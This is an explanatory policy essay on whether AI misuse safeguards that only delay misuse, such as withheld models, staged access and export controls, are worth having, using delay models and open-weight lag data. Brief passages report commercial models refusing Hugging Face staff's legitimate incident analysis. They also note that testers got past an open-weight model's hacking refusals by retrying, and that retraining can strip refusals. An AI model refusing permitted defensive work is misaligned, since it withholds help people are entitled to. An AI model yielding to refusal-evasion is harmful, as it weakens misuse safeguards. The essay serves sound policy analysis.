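# Is buying time a meaningful AI safety strategy? The value of safeguards that delay misuse without preventing it

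## What does it mean for a safety measure to buy time?

Many measures against AI misuse can delay it but not prevent it permanently. Misuse here means deliberately using an AI model to do harm, such as breaking into a power company's computers or making a biological weapon. Defenders of these measures say they buy time, meaning that they keep a dangerous ability out of most people's hands for months or years, until someone builds another model with the same ability, steals the original or finds a way around its restrictions.

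In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that Anthropic did not release the model to the public but gave it first to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software, so that they could find and repair flaws in their software. Two months later, in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic wrote that it expected many other companies to have models of the same class "within 6 to 12 months", possibly without protections against misuse.

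Mythos Preview is a *closed model*, meaning that outsiders can use it only through a service its developer controls. The developer does not release the model's *weights*, the numbers learned in training that anyone with enough hardware could use to run it. Developers of *open-weight* models publish the weights, so anyone can download, run and modify the models. A *frontier model* is one of the most capable models at a given time. The models best at hacking have so far always been closed, and open-weight models have caught up with them after a *lag*. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), estimates this lag at four to seven months. A *safeguard* is any measure meant to keep a model from doing harm, such as training it to refuse dangerous requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, or limiting who can use it.

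### What a measure can hold back, and what ends the delay

Anthropic restricted access to the model. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, a paper from the think tank IAPS, calls this a differential access program. A *staged release*, in which a developer publishes a model in steps and watches for harm in between, works similarly. The delay ends when a rival offers an equally good model or the developer widens access. Anthropic has done so gradually. It added about 150 organisations in June 2026, and in October it invited qualifying security professionals to apply for one of three levels of access.

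Other measures delay misuse by protecting a model's weights. A theft, a leak or a decision to publish the weights ends that delay immediately, and nobody can recall the copies. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Llama, a model that Meta offered to researchers on request and that was leaked online one week later.

A developer can also let everyone use a model but train it to refuse certain requests, and add filters and monitoring. A user who finds a wording that gets past these defences ends the delay, at least for themselves. The developer of a closed model may notice and restore the protection by fixing the gap and banning the account, which isn't possible with an open-weight model. When the open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused hacking tasks from AISI's testers, they got past the refusals by asking a few more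 times. People who hold the weights can also retrain a model to stop refusing, often cheaply.

Finally, governments can restrict the specialised chips that a rival needs to train or run a comparable model, chiefly through export controls. Smuggling weakens this barrier over time. So do better training methods, which customs enforcement cannot stop, because they achieve the same result with fewer chips.

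The total delay is the time an attacker needs to get a *substitute*, a model from any source that is good enough for the purpose, by the quickest route, not the sum of these delays. However well Anthropic guards the weights of Mythos Preview, withholding the model stops protecting the world's software once an equally capable model appears without safeguards.

### Toner's argument

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who works at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology in Washington, explains the value of such delays in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). She agrees with advocates of much tighter control that advanced models could make it far easier to hack critical infrastructure or release new pathogens. She also agrees that enough people want to do such things that some will try, that society cannot at present reliably stop them, and that a single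 success could kill thousands or millions. But she rejects the conclusion many people draw from this, that the only remedy is to stop such models from spreading at all.

Her reason is that training the best model of the day costs more every year, but once a model has reached a given level of ability, the cost of matching it falls quickly. Bernardi and colleagues report that the computing for OpenAI's GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in 2020, and that two years later the company Mosaic advertised the same performance for a tenth of the price. Toner's own example, in *Helen Toner* (2025), an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, is the Chinese company DeepSeek. It spent less than American companies to match what they had achieved one or two months before, or six to nine months before if one counts its base model.

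Toner therefore argues that a restriction can last if it has a *frontier target*, meaning that it applies to whichever models are the most advanced at the time. Those models take enormous computing clusters, with perhaps hundreds of thousands of chips, so only a few companies can build them and a regulator can keep finding those companies. The number of companies to regulate doesn't grow as older models become cheaper, because the restriction no longer covers those models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed a restriction of this kind. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) describes his proposal as one under which companies would wait 60 to 90 days after training a new frontier model before using it in their own AI research.

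Misuse presents a *fixed-capability target*. The relevant threshold is a model's ability to help a novice hack the power grid or make smallpox in a garage, and it stays fixed while the price of reaching it falls. Toner writes that a task that demands a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop with a good gaming chip only a couple of years later. A government that wants to prevent misuse has to watch more people each year.

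She uses uranium as an example. Nuclear nonproliferation works fairly well because a bomb takes a lot of highly enriched uranium, which few facilities can produce. If technical progress kept lowering both the amount and the enrichment required, inspections would become more invasive and less effective. Inspectors could start by watching the large plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a few acres of land, since ordinary soil contains traces of uranium, and they would still miss people.

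Some people object that the frontier is what matters even for misuse, because defenders who have the best model can protect themselves against anything weaker. Toner thinks this can work in some cases, and she counts it among the uses of a delay. But in the podcast she pointed out that a disaffected teenager can use a newly released model for an attack much sooner than thousands of infrastructure operators can work through their old code. Even if AI favours defenders in the long run, there is a dangerous period before they catch up.

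She wants policy to focus on the time between a capability appearing in frontier models and reaching widely available ones. She calls this an *adaptation buffer*, a limited period in which people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. For cybersecurity, she suggests teaching infrastructure operators what attacks to expect, using the best models to build defensive tools before equivalent models become widely available, and planning how to recover from large attacks. Much of the preparation she has in mind, such as police work against terrorist plots, doesn't involve AI.

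The buffer grows if it ends later or starts earlier. Modest restrictions delay the date when an ability becomes widely available, and Toner values companies' current practice of keeping new frontier models closed while open equivalents follow months or years later. Better forecasting lets preparation start earlier. AI companies now run uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people with tasks on the way to a biological weapon, and a worrying trend in the results is a warning before the ability itself has arrived. Toner judged in 2025 that the buffer for models that help novices make known pathogens had already begun. Forecasting seems to have the smaller downside, since it takes nothing away from legitimate users. But it doesn't slow attackers, so its value depends entirely on the preparation it prompts.

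### The case for lasting nonproliferation

Toner was arguing against *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a paper by an AI safety researcher, a former chief executive of Google and the founder of the data company Scale AI. The paper argues that states should keep advanced chips and weaponizable AI models away from terrorists, as great powers have long done with fissile material, chemical weapons and dangerous pathogens.

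Their programme has three parts. Compute security means treating advanced chips like enriched uranium: sellers need a licence, owners report every resale, inspectors visit, and the chips can check their location and shut down if they are in a prohibited country. Information security means guarding model weights against well-funded terrorist groups and insiders. In their view, guarding weights against a superpower is implausible. Information security also includes an international agreement not to publish the weights of any model with the skill of an expert virologist, because published weights are "irreversibly proliferated". AI security covers refusals, filters and identity checks, with fuller access for researchers who can show a legitimate need.

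The plan centres on chips because they are physical objects that officials can count, and because computing power predicts a model's ability so well. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a correlation of more than 95% between the computing power behind a model and its benchmark performance. This is good evidence that a group with few chips will stay behind the leaders, but weaker evidence that it will stay below a particular danger line, since the computing power needed to reach that line keeps shrinking. The two sides disagree here, and Toner has the stronger argument on misuse, unless costs stop falling before a small group can afford to reach the line.

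Biology is the hardest case for Toner. On the 80,000 Hours podcast in September 2025, Rob Wiblin told her that many people resist her view because they see no good way to adapt. If amateurs could create new pandemics, coping with them might cost so much that prevention would be the only choice. Toner replied that she objects to nonproliferation because she thinks it will fail and the models will spread anyway, not because it is unpleasant. That is a reason not to rely on restriction alone, but it does not show that protections would be ready in time. Toner acknowledges in her original essay that a short buffer, or a sudden advance that makes models already in circulation better at hacking, could still end in catastrophe. She also does not extend the argument to AI systems that escape human control, a danger people have no experience adapting to.

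In practice the two positions overlap considerably. Toner accepts that each of the three parts could have a place, and she finds chip export controls promising for frontier targets. She also reports that when she presses people who call for nonproliferation, many turn out to want something milder, such as a delay of a year or two before open release, better protection against Chinese theft, or time for defenders to get ready. She doesn't object to these aims, but she does object to restriction as a permanent answer to misuse, which is what she takes Hendrycks and colleagues to be proposing. *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), a commentary in AI Frontiers, objects to the nuclear comparison for a different reason, arguing that it inflates expectations and distracts from practical rules for particular sectors.

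### What the time is for

The idea that society should prepare for AI abilities to spread predates Toner's term. In 2024, Bernardi and colleagues distinguished *capability-modifying* interventions, which change what AI systems can do or who can get them, from *adaptation*, which reduces the harm while taking the systems and their spread as given. They borrowed the contrast from climate policy, which can cut emissions or build sea walls. They also noted that limits on absolute ability would apply to ever smaller actors as costs fell, and that limits on relative ability might hold up better. This is close to Toner's distinction between fixed and frontier targets.

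Adaptation can work at three points. Take a criminal who uses AI to write convincing emails that trick employees into giving up their passwords. *Avoidance* makes the attempt harder or riskier, for example by hiding staff contact details. *Defence* lets the attempt happen but makes it fail, because the staff have had training or only a few of them can open sensitive files. *Remedy* limits the damage once the criminal is inside. For example, a company might have planted false documents among the real ones. Toner added timing to this scheme. Restriction and adaptation work together when restriction gives people months in which to adapt.

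How much good those months do depends partly on how long the delay lasts and how fast people build protection. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) treats the danger of an open release as relative to the society that receives it, so the same model may be tolerable in a well-prepared country but not in an unprepared one. By that reasoning, a delay in which nobody prepares only postpones the harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes current efforts to prepare as uneven and largely untested.

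The value of a delay also depends on whom it affects. A restriction may stop amateurs but barely hinder an intelligence service, or it may stop defenders as well. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign person could use two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) reports that Anthropic switched the models off for every customer worldwide because it could not check each user's nationality in real time.

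The last quantity is the harm that the safeguard itself causes. A filter that blocks questions about virology hinders the students and scientists who study disease, as Bernardi and colleagues note. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that gated releases and export controls could concentrate power in a few companies and government agencies. It adds that keeping models away from bad actors may draw money and political attention away from repairing vulnerable infrastructure. That would slow the repairs that the restrictions were meant to buy time for.

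## When is a delay worth having?

The obvious objection to buying time is that it only postpones harm. If criminals will have an equally good hacking model by next summer, keeping this one from them until then seems to change little besides the date of their attacks.

A delay merely postpones some harms. A terrorist group that plans a single attack, and will carry it out as soon as it has the means, will attack six months later if it gets the means six months later. But a delay prevents some extortion, even if nobody uses the time to prepare. A gang that can extort 20 hospitals a year with a model's help will extort about ten fewer if it gets the model six months late, because it has limited staff and cannot make up the lost months afterwards.

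A delay can also give defenders time to build protection that outlasts it, for example by fixing software or training hospital staff to restore their systems from backups. These measures reduce harm for years after the model has spread, and they work no matter where attackers got their model.

The remaining gain is knowledge, which matters most before a step that nobody can undo. Publishing a model's weights is such a step, and Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, counts a separate one-time cost for it. Suppose, as an illustration, that a developer sees an 80% chance that publishing would bring benefits worth 20 units and a 20% chance that it would cause a loss of 100. Publishing now has an expected value of minus 4, so the developer should keep the weights private. But if half a year of testing would show which case is real, the developer can wait, publish only if the model proves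 safe, and expect a gain of nearly 16. The same half-year is worth nothing if no test can tell the cases apart. It is worth less for a closed model, which the developer can release, monitor and withdraw if necessary.

### What half a year is worth

The figures in this example are invented and only meant to compare the size of the gains. Suppose misuse of a model does society 10 units of harm a year forever, starting on the day attackers get it. If people discount the future at 5% a year, harm a year away counts for about 5% less than harm today. The total future harm is then 10 ÷ 0.05 = 200 units in today's terms.

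Withholding the model for half a year removes the first half-year of misuse. This saves 5 units before discounting and 200 × (1 − e^(−0.025)), or about 4.9 units, after discounting, where 0.025 is the annual discount rate times half a year.

Now suppose that defenders use the half-year to develop a protection that permanently cuts misuse by 5%, starting when the delay ends. It saves 0.5 units a year. That is worth 10 units on the day it starts and about 9.8 today, about twice as much as the delay itself. At a discount rate of 1%, the delay is still worth about 5 units, but the protection is worth about 50.

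So the objection is right about scale. By itself, the half-year removes only about 2.5% of the total harm, and most of the value comes from what defenders do with it. But the protection's 9.8 units count toward the delay's value only if the protection lasts and defenders would not have built it without the delay. If attackers find a way around it after five years, it saves only about 2.2 units, and it has to last about 14 years to save as much as the delay itself did. If defenders would have finished it on the same date anyway, the delay is worth only 4.9 units. If the delay only made them finish a year sooner, that adds about half a unit.

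The value of the delay alone depends on what eventually ends the harm. Toner expects a dangerous period before defenders catch up, so suppose that misuse lasts five years instead of for ever and does about 44 units of harm in total. If defences will make the model harmless on a fixed date, regardless of when attacks begin, a six-month delay shortens the dangerous period by six months. It still saves 4.9 units, which is now 11% of the total. But if defenders start work only when the attacks start, the whole five-year period moves back by six months, so the delay does little more than postpone the harm and saves about 1.1 units.

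### What the delay costs

Withholding a model also stops legitimate users from benefiting from it. In the example, if they would have gained 10 units a year from the model, a delay that nobody uses to prepare saves nothing on balance. If the lasting protection is included, the lost benefits would have to reach about 30 units a year to cancel the gain. Besides the work people do with a model, Commey lists benefits such as privacy, competition, outsiders' ability to audit the model, and services that keep running when one provider fails.

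Some of the people who go without are defenders. In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent broke into part of the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Commey recounts that the company's staff first tried to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events using commercial models, which refused because the records contained real attack commands and malicious code. The staff finished the job with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model run on their own machines. Hugging Face did not name the companies whose models refused, and a single incident cannot show how often this happens. Such refusals still matter when judging a delay, because defenders without good tools build protection more slowly, and most of the gain from a delay comes from that protection.

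A *defender-first window*, in which selected defenders get the model before the public does, is meant to keep the gain and avoid this cost. Mythos Preview is an example. The window gives those defenders a head start only if they finish their work before attackers have a model of their own.

### The chance that protection comes first

Commey derives the probability of that. The selected defenders receive the model on day one. From then on three things can happen: the defenders finish putting a protection into use, a capable attacker obtains a substitute, or the developer releases the model to the public. The window succeeds if the defenders finish before either of the other two events. The probability of success is

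[m/(m+s)] × [1 − e^(−(m+s)t)]

The *deployment rate*, m, is the chance per year that defenders finish putting the protection into use. The *substitution rate*, s, is the chance per year that the attacker obtains a substitute by any route. The window lasts t years. A rate can be greater than 1 because it is the chance over a very short time, scaled up to a year. For example, a rate of 2.5 means a chance of roughly 2.5/365, or 0.7%, on any given day. The average wait is 1 divided by the rate, so at a rate of 2.5 it is 0.4 years, or just under five months.

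The formula comes from multiplying two terms and adding up the product over every moment x in the window. The first term is the probability density for the defenders finishing at x, m × e^(−mx), and the second is the probability that the attacker still has no substitute at x, e^(−sx). In the result, the factor 1 − e^(−(m+s)t) is the chance that at least one side finishes before the public release, and m/(m+s) is the chance that, given that one does, the defenders finish first.

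In Commey's baseline, m = 2.5 and s = 0.95, so defenders need just under five months on average and the attacker just over a year. With a one-year window, the first factor is 2.5/3.45, or 0.72, and the second is 0.97, so the probability of success is about 0.70. Commey also gives a case with slow defenders and a quick attacker, where m = 0.5 and s = 4. Defenders then need two years on average and the attacker three months, and the probability of success for the same one-year window falls to about 0.11.

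| Length of the window | m = 2.5, s = 0.95 | m = 0.5, s = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.42 | 0.08 |
| 6 months | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| 1 year | 0.70 | 0.11 |
| 2 years | 0.72 | 0.11 |
| No end date | 0.72 | 0.11 |

A longer window hardly helps defenders who are slow. As t grows, the second factor approaches 1 and the probability approaches m/(m+s), which is 0.5/4.5, or 1/9. Even never releasing the model would not raise the probability above that, because the attacker would nearly always get a substitute elsewhere first. Doubling the defenders' speed would raise the one-year figure from 0.11 to 0.20. Commey also proves that if the head start is the window's only benefit and every day of waiting has some downside, the best length shrinks towards zero as attackers get faster.

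Substitutes also reduce the saving from the delay. The earlier example assumed that attackers would go without the model for the full half-year. If they might find a substitute at any time, at Commey's baseline rate of 0.95, the expected saving falls from 4.9 units to 3.9. At a rate of 4, it falls to 2.1.

These results assume that the rates stay constant, so an attacker who has searched for eleven months is no closer to success than on the first day, and defenders have some chance of finishing in the first week. In real projects, repairing a power company's control software takes a minimum amount of time, and attackers may get nothing for months and then everything on the day a rival publishes its weights. Assuming constant rates moves the probability of success away from 0 and 1. If the slow defenders needed exactly two years and the attacker exactly three months, the probability would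 be zero, so the whole 0.11 comes from lucky early finishes. If both sides took exactly their average times in the baseline case, success would be certain.

The formula also defines failure strictly. Protection that is ready a week after the attacker gets a substitute counts as a failure, although it would still prevent most of the later harm. Defenders' work can therefore still be useful even when the formula gives them a low probability of being ready first.

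Commey calls the input values illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones. AISI estimates that open-weight models trail by four to seven months, but this doesn't measure s, because a particular attacker may steal a model sooner or need longer to make a published one work. If the average wait for a substitute were six months, s would be 2, and the baseline probability for a one-year window would fall from 0.70 to 0.55.

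### Vaults and alarms

Physical security has a simpler version of the same comparison. Schwartau, a writer on computer security, states it as P > D + R, meaning that a barrier must protect for longer than it takes to detect an intruder and then react. Slides on protecting physical sites from Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, give the same rule. A vault door, for example, only has to hold off a burglar with a cutting torch until the police arrive. Without an alarm, the door would only make the burglary take longer.

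Schwartau's example is a jewellery shop with an ordinary glass window. One hammer blow breaks it, so the protection time, P, is zero. The alarm goes off within a second, and the robbers reckon they have two minutes before the police come. The shop is therefore exposed for 121 seconds, and the owner can ask how much a thief could carry away in that time. Schwartau recommends that defenders of computer networks also assume P is zero, since nobody can say how long a firewall will hold, and work on speeding up detection and reaction.

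The comparison with AI is closest for safeguards on closed models. If a user needs several hours to get past a model's refusals and the developer notices and closes the account within an hour, the refusals have delayed the user long enough, even though they would eventually have failed. For a withheld model, the reaction is repairing software or preparing hospitals, which takes months but can start before any attack, whereas the police have to wait for the alarm.

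### What software deadlines show

People who find flaws in other companies' software have long faced a similar choice. They usually tell the company privately and keep the flaw secret while it prepares a fix. Publishing the details lets users protect themselves, but attackers can use them too. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) analyses how long the secrecy should last. Commey points out that a defender-first window has the same structure. The company's fix corresponds to the defenders' protection, and an attacker who finds the flaw independently corresponds to one who obtains a substitute.

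Commey's formula keeps the defenders' speed the same however long the secret period is, but Arora and colleagues account for a shorter deadline pushing the company to work faster. A software company doesn't bear all of its customers' losses, so it tends to take longer over a fix than would be best for society. If cutting the secret period from a year to six months made defenders work twice as fast, the baseline probability would rise from 0.70 to 0.80. If their speed didn't change, it would fall to 0.60.

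Most of the evidence on whether deadlines speed up fixes comes from Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for unknown flaws in widely used software. For more than a decade, its members had let companies choose when to publish flaws, and many fixes took over six months while some never came. The team then began publishing the details after 90 days, whether or not a fix existed. Project Zero (2019, last updated July 2025) reports that companies fixed 95.5% of 2,131 flaws under the deadline. One company responded 40% faster over seven years, and another doubled the frequency of its security updates.

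Fixes also kept getting faster while the deadline stayed the same. Schoen (2022) found that companies took 52 days on average in 2021, compared with about 80 three years earlier. However, the samples are small, Project Zero had changed which products it studied, and there is no comparison group of similar flaws without a deadline. Schoen also acknowledges that companies may handle Project Zero's reports ahead of others because they know the team will publish. If so, part of the gain comes from delaying other repairs. Still, a drop in repair time from more than six months to less than two is large, and it fits the incentive that Arora and colleagues describe.

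A deadline has less influence on what happens after the company has written its fix. In Schoen's figures for web browsers, developers of WebKit, the engine inside Apple's Safari, took 12 days on average to publish the corrected code and another 61 days to ship it to users. During those 61 days attackers could study the correction and work out the flaw. Organisations then have to install the update, and *CVEs With a CVSS Score Greater Than or Equal to 9* (2026), a study of the most severe flaws in the public catalogue, places the bottleneck at this stage. It found that the average time from registering a flaw to publishing it had fallen to about 33 days in 2024, but that faster disclosure did not necessarily lead to faster repair. For a defender-first window, m therefore has to cover the whole process up to installation, and a deadline for the software company speeds up only part of it.

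In November 2026, Project Zero and Anthropic both shortened their disclosure deadlines because of AI. In *Policy and Disclosure*, Silvanovich (2026) announced that Project Zero would go from 90 days to 60 in February 2027 and to 30 in January 2028. Three days later, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) set limits of 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others, starting in January 2027. Both organizations reasoned that when one model can find a flaw, another probably can too, so flaws no longer stay secret for months. In Commey's terms, s has risen and waiting is worth less.

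Neither organisation concluded that secrecy is now worthless. Silvanovich explains that an immediate cut to 30 days would have exposed unfixed flaws to attackers while companies were still improving their procedures. Some companies might also have decided they could not meet the deadline and stopped trying. Anthropic will negotiate longer periods for flaws that nobody can fix quickly, such as those in critical infrastructure. A deadline raises the deployment rate only where defenders can work faster.

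Project Zero chooses its deadline and tells the company on the first day. A developer that withholds an AI model can also announce a release date, but a rival can end the window earlier and without warning.

### What the formula leaves out

Commey's formula does not account for leaks from the defenders who get early access. Admitting more organisations gets more software repaired, but each is another place from which a thief could take the model or learn what it has found. Project Zero generally declines to share its reports with third parties because it has seen such sharing lead to leaks and slower fixes. If leaks added 0.5 a year to the baseline substitution rate, the probability for a one-year window would fall from 0.70 to 0.62.

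A hint that a flaw exists may now be enough for attackers to find it. Willis (2025) announced in July that Project Zero would begin naming the affected product within about a week of reporting a flaw, while keeping the details secret. The team considered such a notice of little use to attackers. A year later, Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quoted a developer whose AI agents had found a flaw before the public fix, given only a rough idea of what it concerned. This is one person's experience, but it suggests that early-access programmes have to guard the news that they have found a flaw as well as its details.

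Commey also assumes that attackers and defenders progress independently, which rules out common shocks. A single event, such as the publication of a strong model's weights, can help every attacker on the same day, and it may help defenders too. If an event doubles both rates, the ceiling m/(m+s) stays the same and the race ends sooner. If it helps only attackers, a delay that looked long enough can suddenly become too short, and an average rate calculated from quieter years would not predict this.

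Finally, the formula treats an attacker as having either an adequate substitute or nothing, but a weaker model may be good enough to find flaws in software and still unable to carry out a whole intrusion without help. Some harm then begins well before the attacker fully catches up, and s has a different value for each kind of attack. Protection can also be partial. Commey treats the defenders' work as one representative project that succeeds when they finish it, but Project Zero has seen first attempts at a fix that were incomplete or introduced a new flaw. A hospital whose supplier never joined the programme gets no protection from the window, however quickly the selected defenders finish.

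## How soon do others build an equally capable model?

Instead of stealing a withheld model, an attacker can wait until another company trains one that is just as good and publishes its weights. For hacking, recent estimates put that wait at about four to seven months, but it varies a lot between tasks. In August 2026 an open-weight model came close to matching Mythos Preview, sooner than Anthropic had forecast.

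### Why followers catch up while leaders stay ahead

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain catching up with a short equation. A developer spends i dollars on computing. The hardware of the day turns that money into a number of calculations, f_h(i), and the training methods of the day turn those calculations into a model with performance p:

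p = f_a(f_h(i))

Chips get cheaper and methods improve, so the same i gives a higher p every year.

This improvement has two effects, which occur together. The *access effect* is that a given level of performance costs less each year, so more people can afford it. The *performance effect* is that a given budget buys a better model each year. A small company can now afford what only the leader could build a few years ago, but the leader can also build a better model for the same money.

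In the paper's example, a large AI company, a mid-sized firm and an individual each have a fixed budget, and some ability appears once a model is good enough. The large company builds such a model first, then the firm, then the individual. By the time the individual has one, the large company's model is far more capable. This explains Toner's distinction between fixed-capability and frontier targets.

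Pilz and colleagues report that AI chips doubled in performance per dollar about every two years, and that better methods halved the computing needed for image recognition every nine months. Together, these trends cut the cost of a given result by a factor of about 3.6 each year. The price of one image classifier fell at almost the same pace, from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million to train would cost about $28 million after one year and $8 million after two. A developer with a tenth of the leader's budget would be 1.8 years behind.

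Real followers have been much quicker. The research group Epoch AI publishes an index that combines many benchmarks into one score, and it estimates the computing used for each model. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 150. Less than six months later, the Chinese company Moonshot released the open-weight model Kimi K2.5, which scored 148 with about an eleventh of the computing. If better methods only halved the computing needed every nine months, an elevenfold reduction would have taken more than two and a half years. Epoch AI marks its computing estimate for GPT-5 as speculative, but even a large error would leave most of the difference unexplained. Methods for language models may improve faster than those for image recognition. Followers also learn from published research and from staff who change companies, and they may train on the outputs of the leaders' models. Alternatively,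 the scores may overstate how capable the followers' models are.

The equation also leaves out one factor that widens the lead and another that narrows it. It assumes fixed budgets, but the leaders keep spending more. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic's spending on computing is growing about fourfold a year. The equation also assumes that everyone trains their own model. Once one company has trained a model and published the weights, everyone who can run it gets access at once, without paying for the training again.

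The performance effect helps leaders less when a task has a ceiling. Computers have read handwritten digits with more than 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so the best model can do only slightly better than a decent one. Some misuse may work the same way. If a model is already good enough to break into a hospital's badly protected computers, an attacker gains little from a better one.

### What it costs to run a model

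Attackers who download a model pay only to run it, and the cost of running models has fallen even faster than the cost of training them. Epoch AI tracked prices on six benchmarks over three years and found that the price of reaching a given score fell 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the score. The price of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. The fastest drops came in the last year of the data, so they may not continue. Another analysis, which covered knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering, found a slower fall of about 5- to 10-fold a year.

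Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the frontier within a year. Until then, an attacker needs larger machines, and a company that rents them out has a chance to notice what its customer is doing, whereas nobody can monitor a model running on a home computer.

### How large the lag has been

Researchers usually measure the lag by counting the months between an open-weight model and the first closed model that was as good. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of the group's findings, gives an average lag of three months on the general index in October 2025 and four months in May 2026.

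Estimates of the lag are uncertain, as Kimi K2.6 shows. Moonshot released it in April 2026, and it scored 151.6, just above GPT-5. Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released in November 2025, scored 153.5, so the lag was about five months. But the plausible range for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148.4, which is below GPT-5, to 159.3, which is above GPT-5.4 Pro, a model OpenAI had released six weeks earlier. The ranges for other models are skewed in the same direction, so the ranking is probably more reliable than this range suggests, but a difference of a month or two means little.

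Epoch AI's May estimate puts the average gap between open and closed models at eight points, about the distance from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. OpenAI released those two models eight and a half months apart, so the gap in points suggests a longer lag than the estimate's four months.

A 2026 comparison across 17 benchmarks also found longer lags. It divided each benchmark into score levels and measured how long after the first closed model the first open-weight model passed each level. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview passed several levels in September 2024, and DeepSeek's R1 passed them 4.3 months later. In 2026 the lag was four to six months on benchmarks with public questions and eight to ten months on those with private questions. Both lags had grown since R1 appeared in January 2025.

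For hacking, by contrast, the lag shrank. AISI measured a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, and four to seven months in July 2026. The newer figure comes from two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, such as analysing an unfamiliar program or breaking weak encryption. The easiest were suited to someone with a technical background but little security experience, while the eight hardest usually require an expert with at least ten years of it. The testers gave each model five attempts at every task. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well at every level of difficulty as the best closed models of four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind.

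The second test was a simulated attack on a company network with about 20 computers. The model starts inside the network and has to complete 32 steps in order, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model released just under seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than a closed model that was not at the frontier even seven months earlier. AISI puts less weight on this result because it has fewer such networks than short tasks, and because a model with the necessary hacking skill may still stall if it cannot plan for long enough.

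The open-weight models were also cheaper. A full run on the network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could therefore make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus, which matters if one success is enough.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2 separately. It judged the model's hacking ability similar to that of Opus 4.6, from February 2026, a lag of four months that matches AISI's figure (CAISI, 2026). The model's overall ability was closer to that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025, which put it six months behind.

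The most recent estimate is that open-weight models are six to seven months behind in hacking ability. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* bases this estimate on a version of Epoch AI's index built from hacking benchmarks.

| Date of the estimate | What the testers compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI's general index | 3 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI's general index | 4 months |
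| 2026 | 9 benchmarks with public questions | 4–6 months |
| 2026 | 8 benchmarks with private questions | 8–10 months |
| July 2026 | AISI's short hacking tasks | 4–5 months |
| July 2026 | AISI's simulated network, best open-weight model | just under 7 months |
| July 2026 | CAISI's overall assessment of GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
| September 2026 | Epoch AI's test of reasoning about furniture assembly | about 7 months |
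| October 2026 | Barry's comparison on the hacking index | 6–7 months |

### Level on one test and far behind on another

A single figure for the lag doesn't show how uneven the models are. In July 2026 AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, Moonshot's next model, and turned off the American models' safeguards to compare ability alone. One test, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs programs from websites. The model earns credit for each stage on the way to a full exploit, which lets the attacker run any code they like. Kimi K3 scored 32%, above GLM-5.2's 24% but significantly below the leading American models (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026).

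Kimi K3 could carry out the early stages of an exploit but produced no full exploits, while the best models produced 20 on average. On the simulated network, it reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. In May, an updated version of Mythos Preview had completed it in six of ten, according to Shah (2026) in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*.

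Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that it scored 84.5% on the CyberGym benchmark, slightly above the 83.8% of Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 more than doubled GLM-5.2's score on ExploitBench, but still earned only 54.4% of the available credit.

CyberGym tests whether a model can crash a program when given a description of an old flaw, while ExploitBench tests whether it can turn a flaw into control of the program. Top models are also close to the highest achievable score on CyberGym. Epoch AI estimates in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) that about 5% of its tasks are described too vaguely to solve, and suspects that the remaining differences between top models mean little. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that every benchmark is designed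 to be hard for the models of the day and that a few generations later all models do well on it, so the followers seem to have caught up.

Small differences in reliability also grow over a long attack. If one model gets each step right 98% of the time and another 90%, they look similar on single steps, but over 32 steps in a row the first succeeds 52% of the time (0.98^32) and the second only 3% (0.90^32). Real models can retry a failed step, so the difference is usually smaller, but this effect helps explain why open-weight models do better on AISI's short tasks than on its network.

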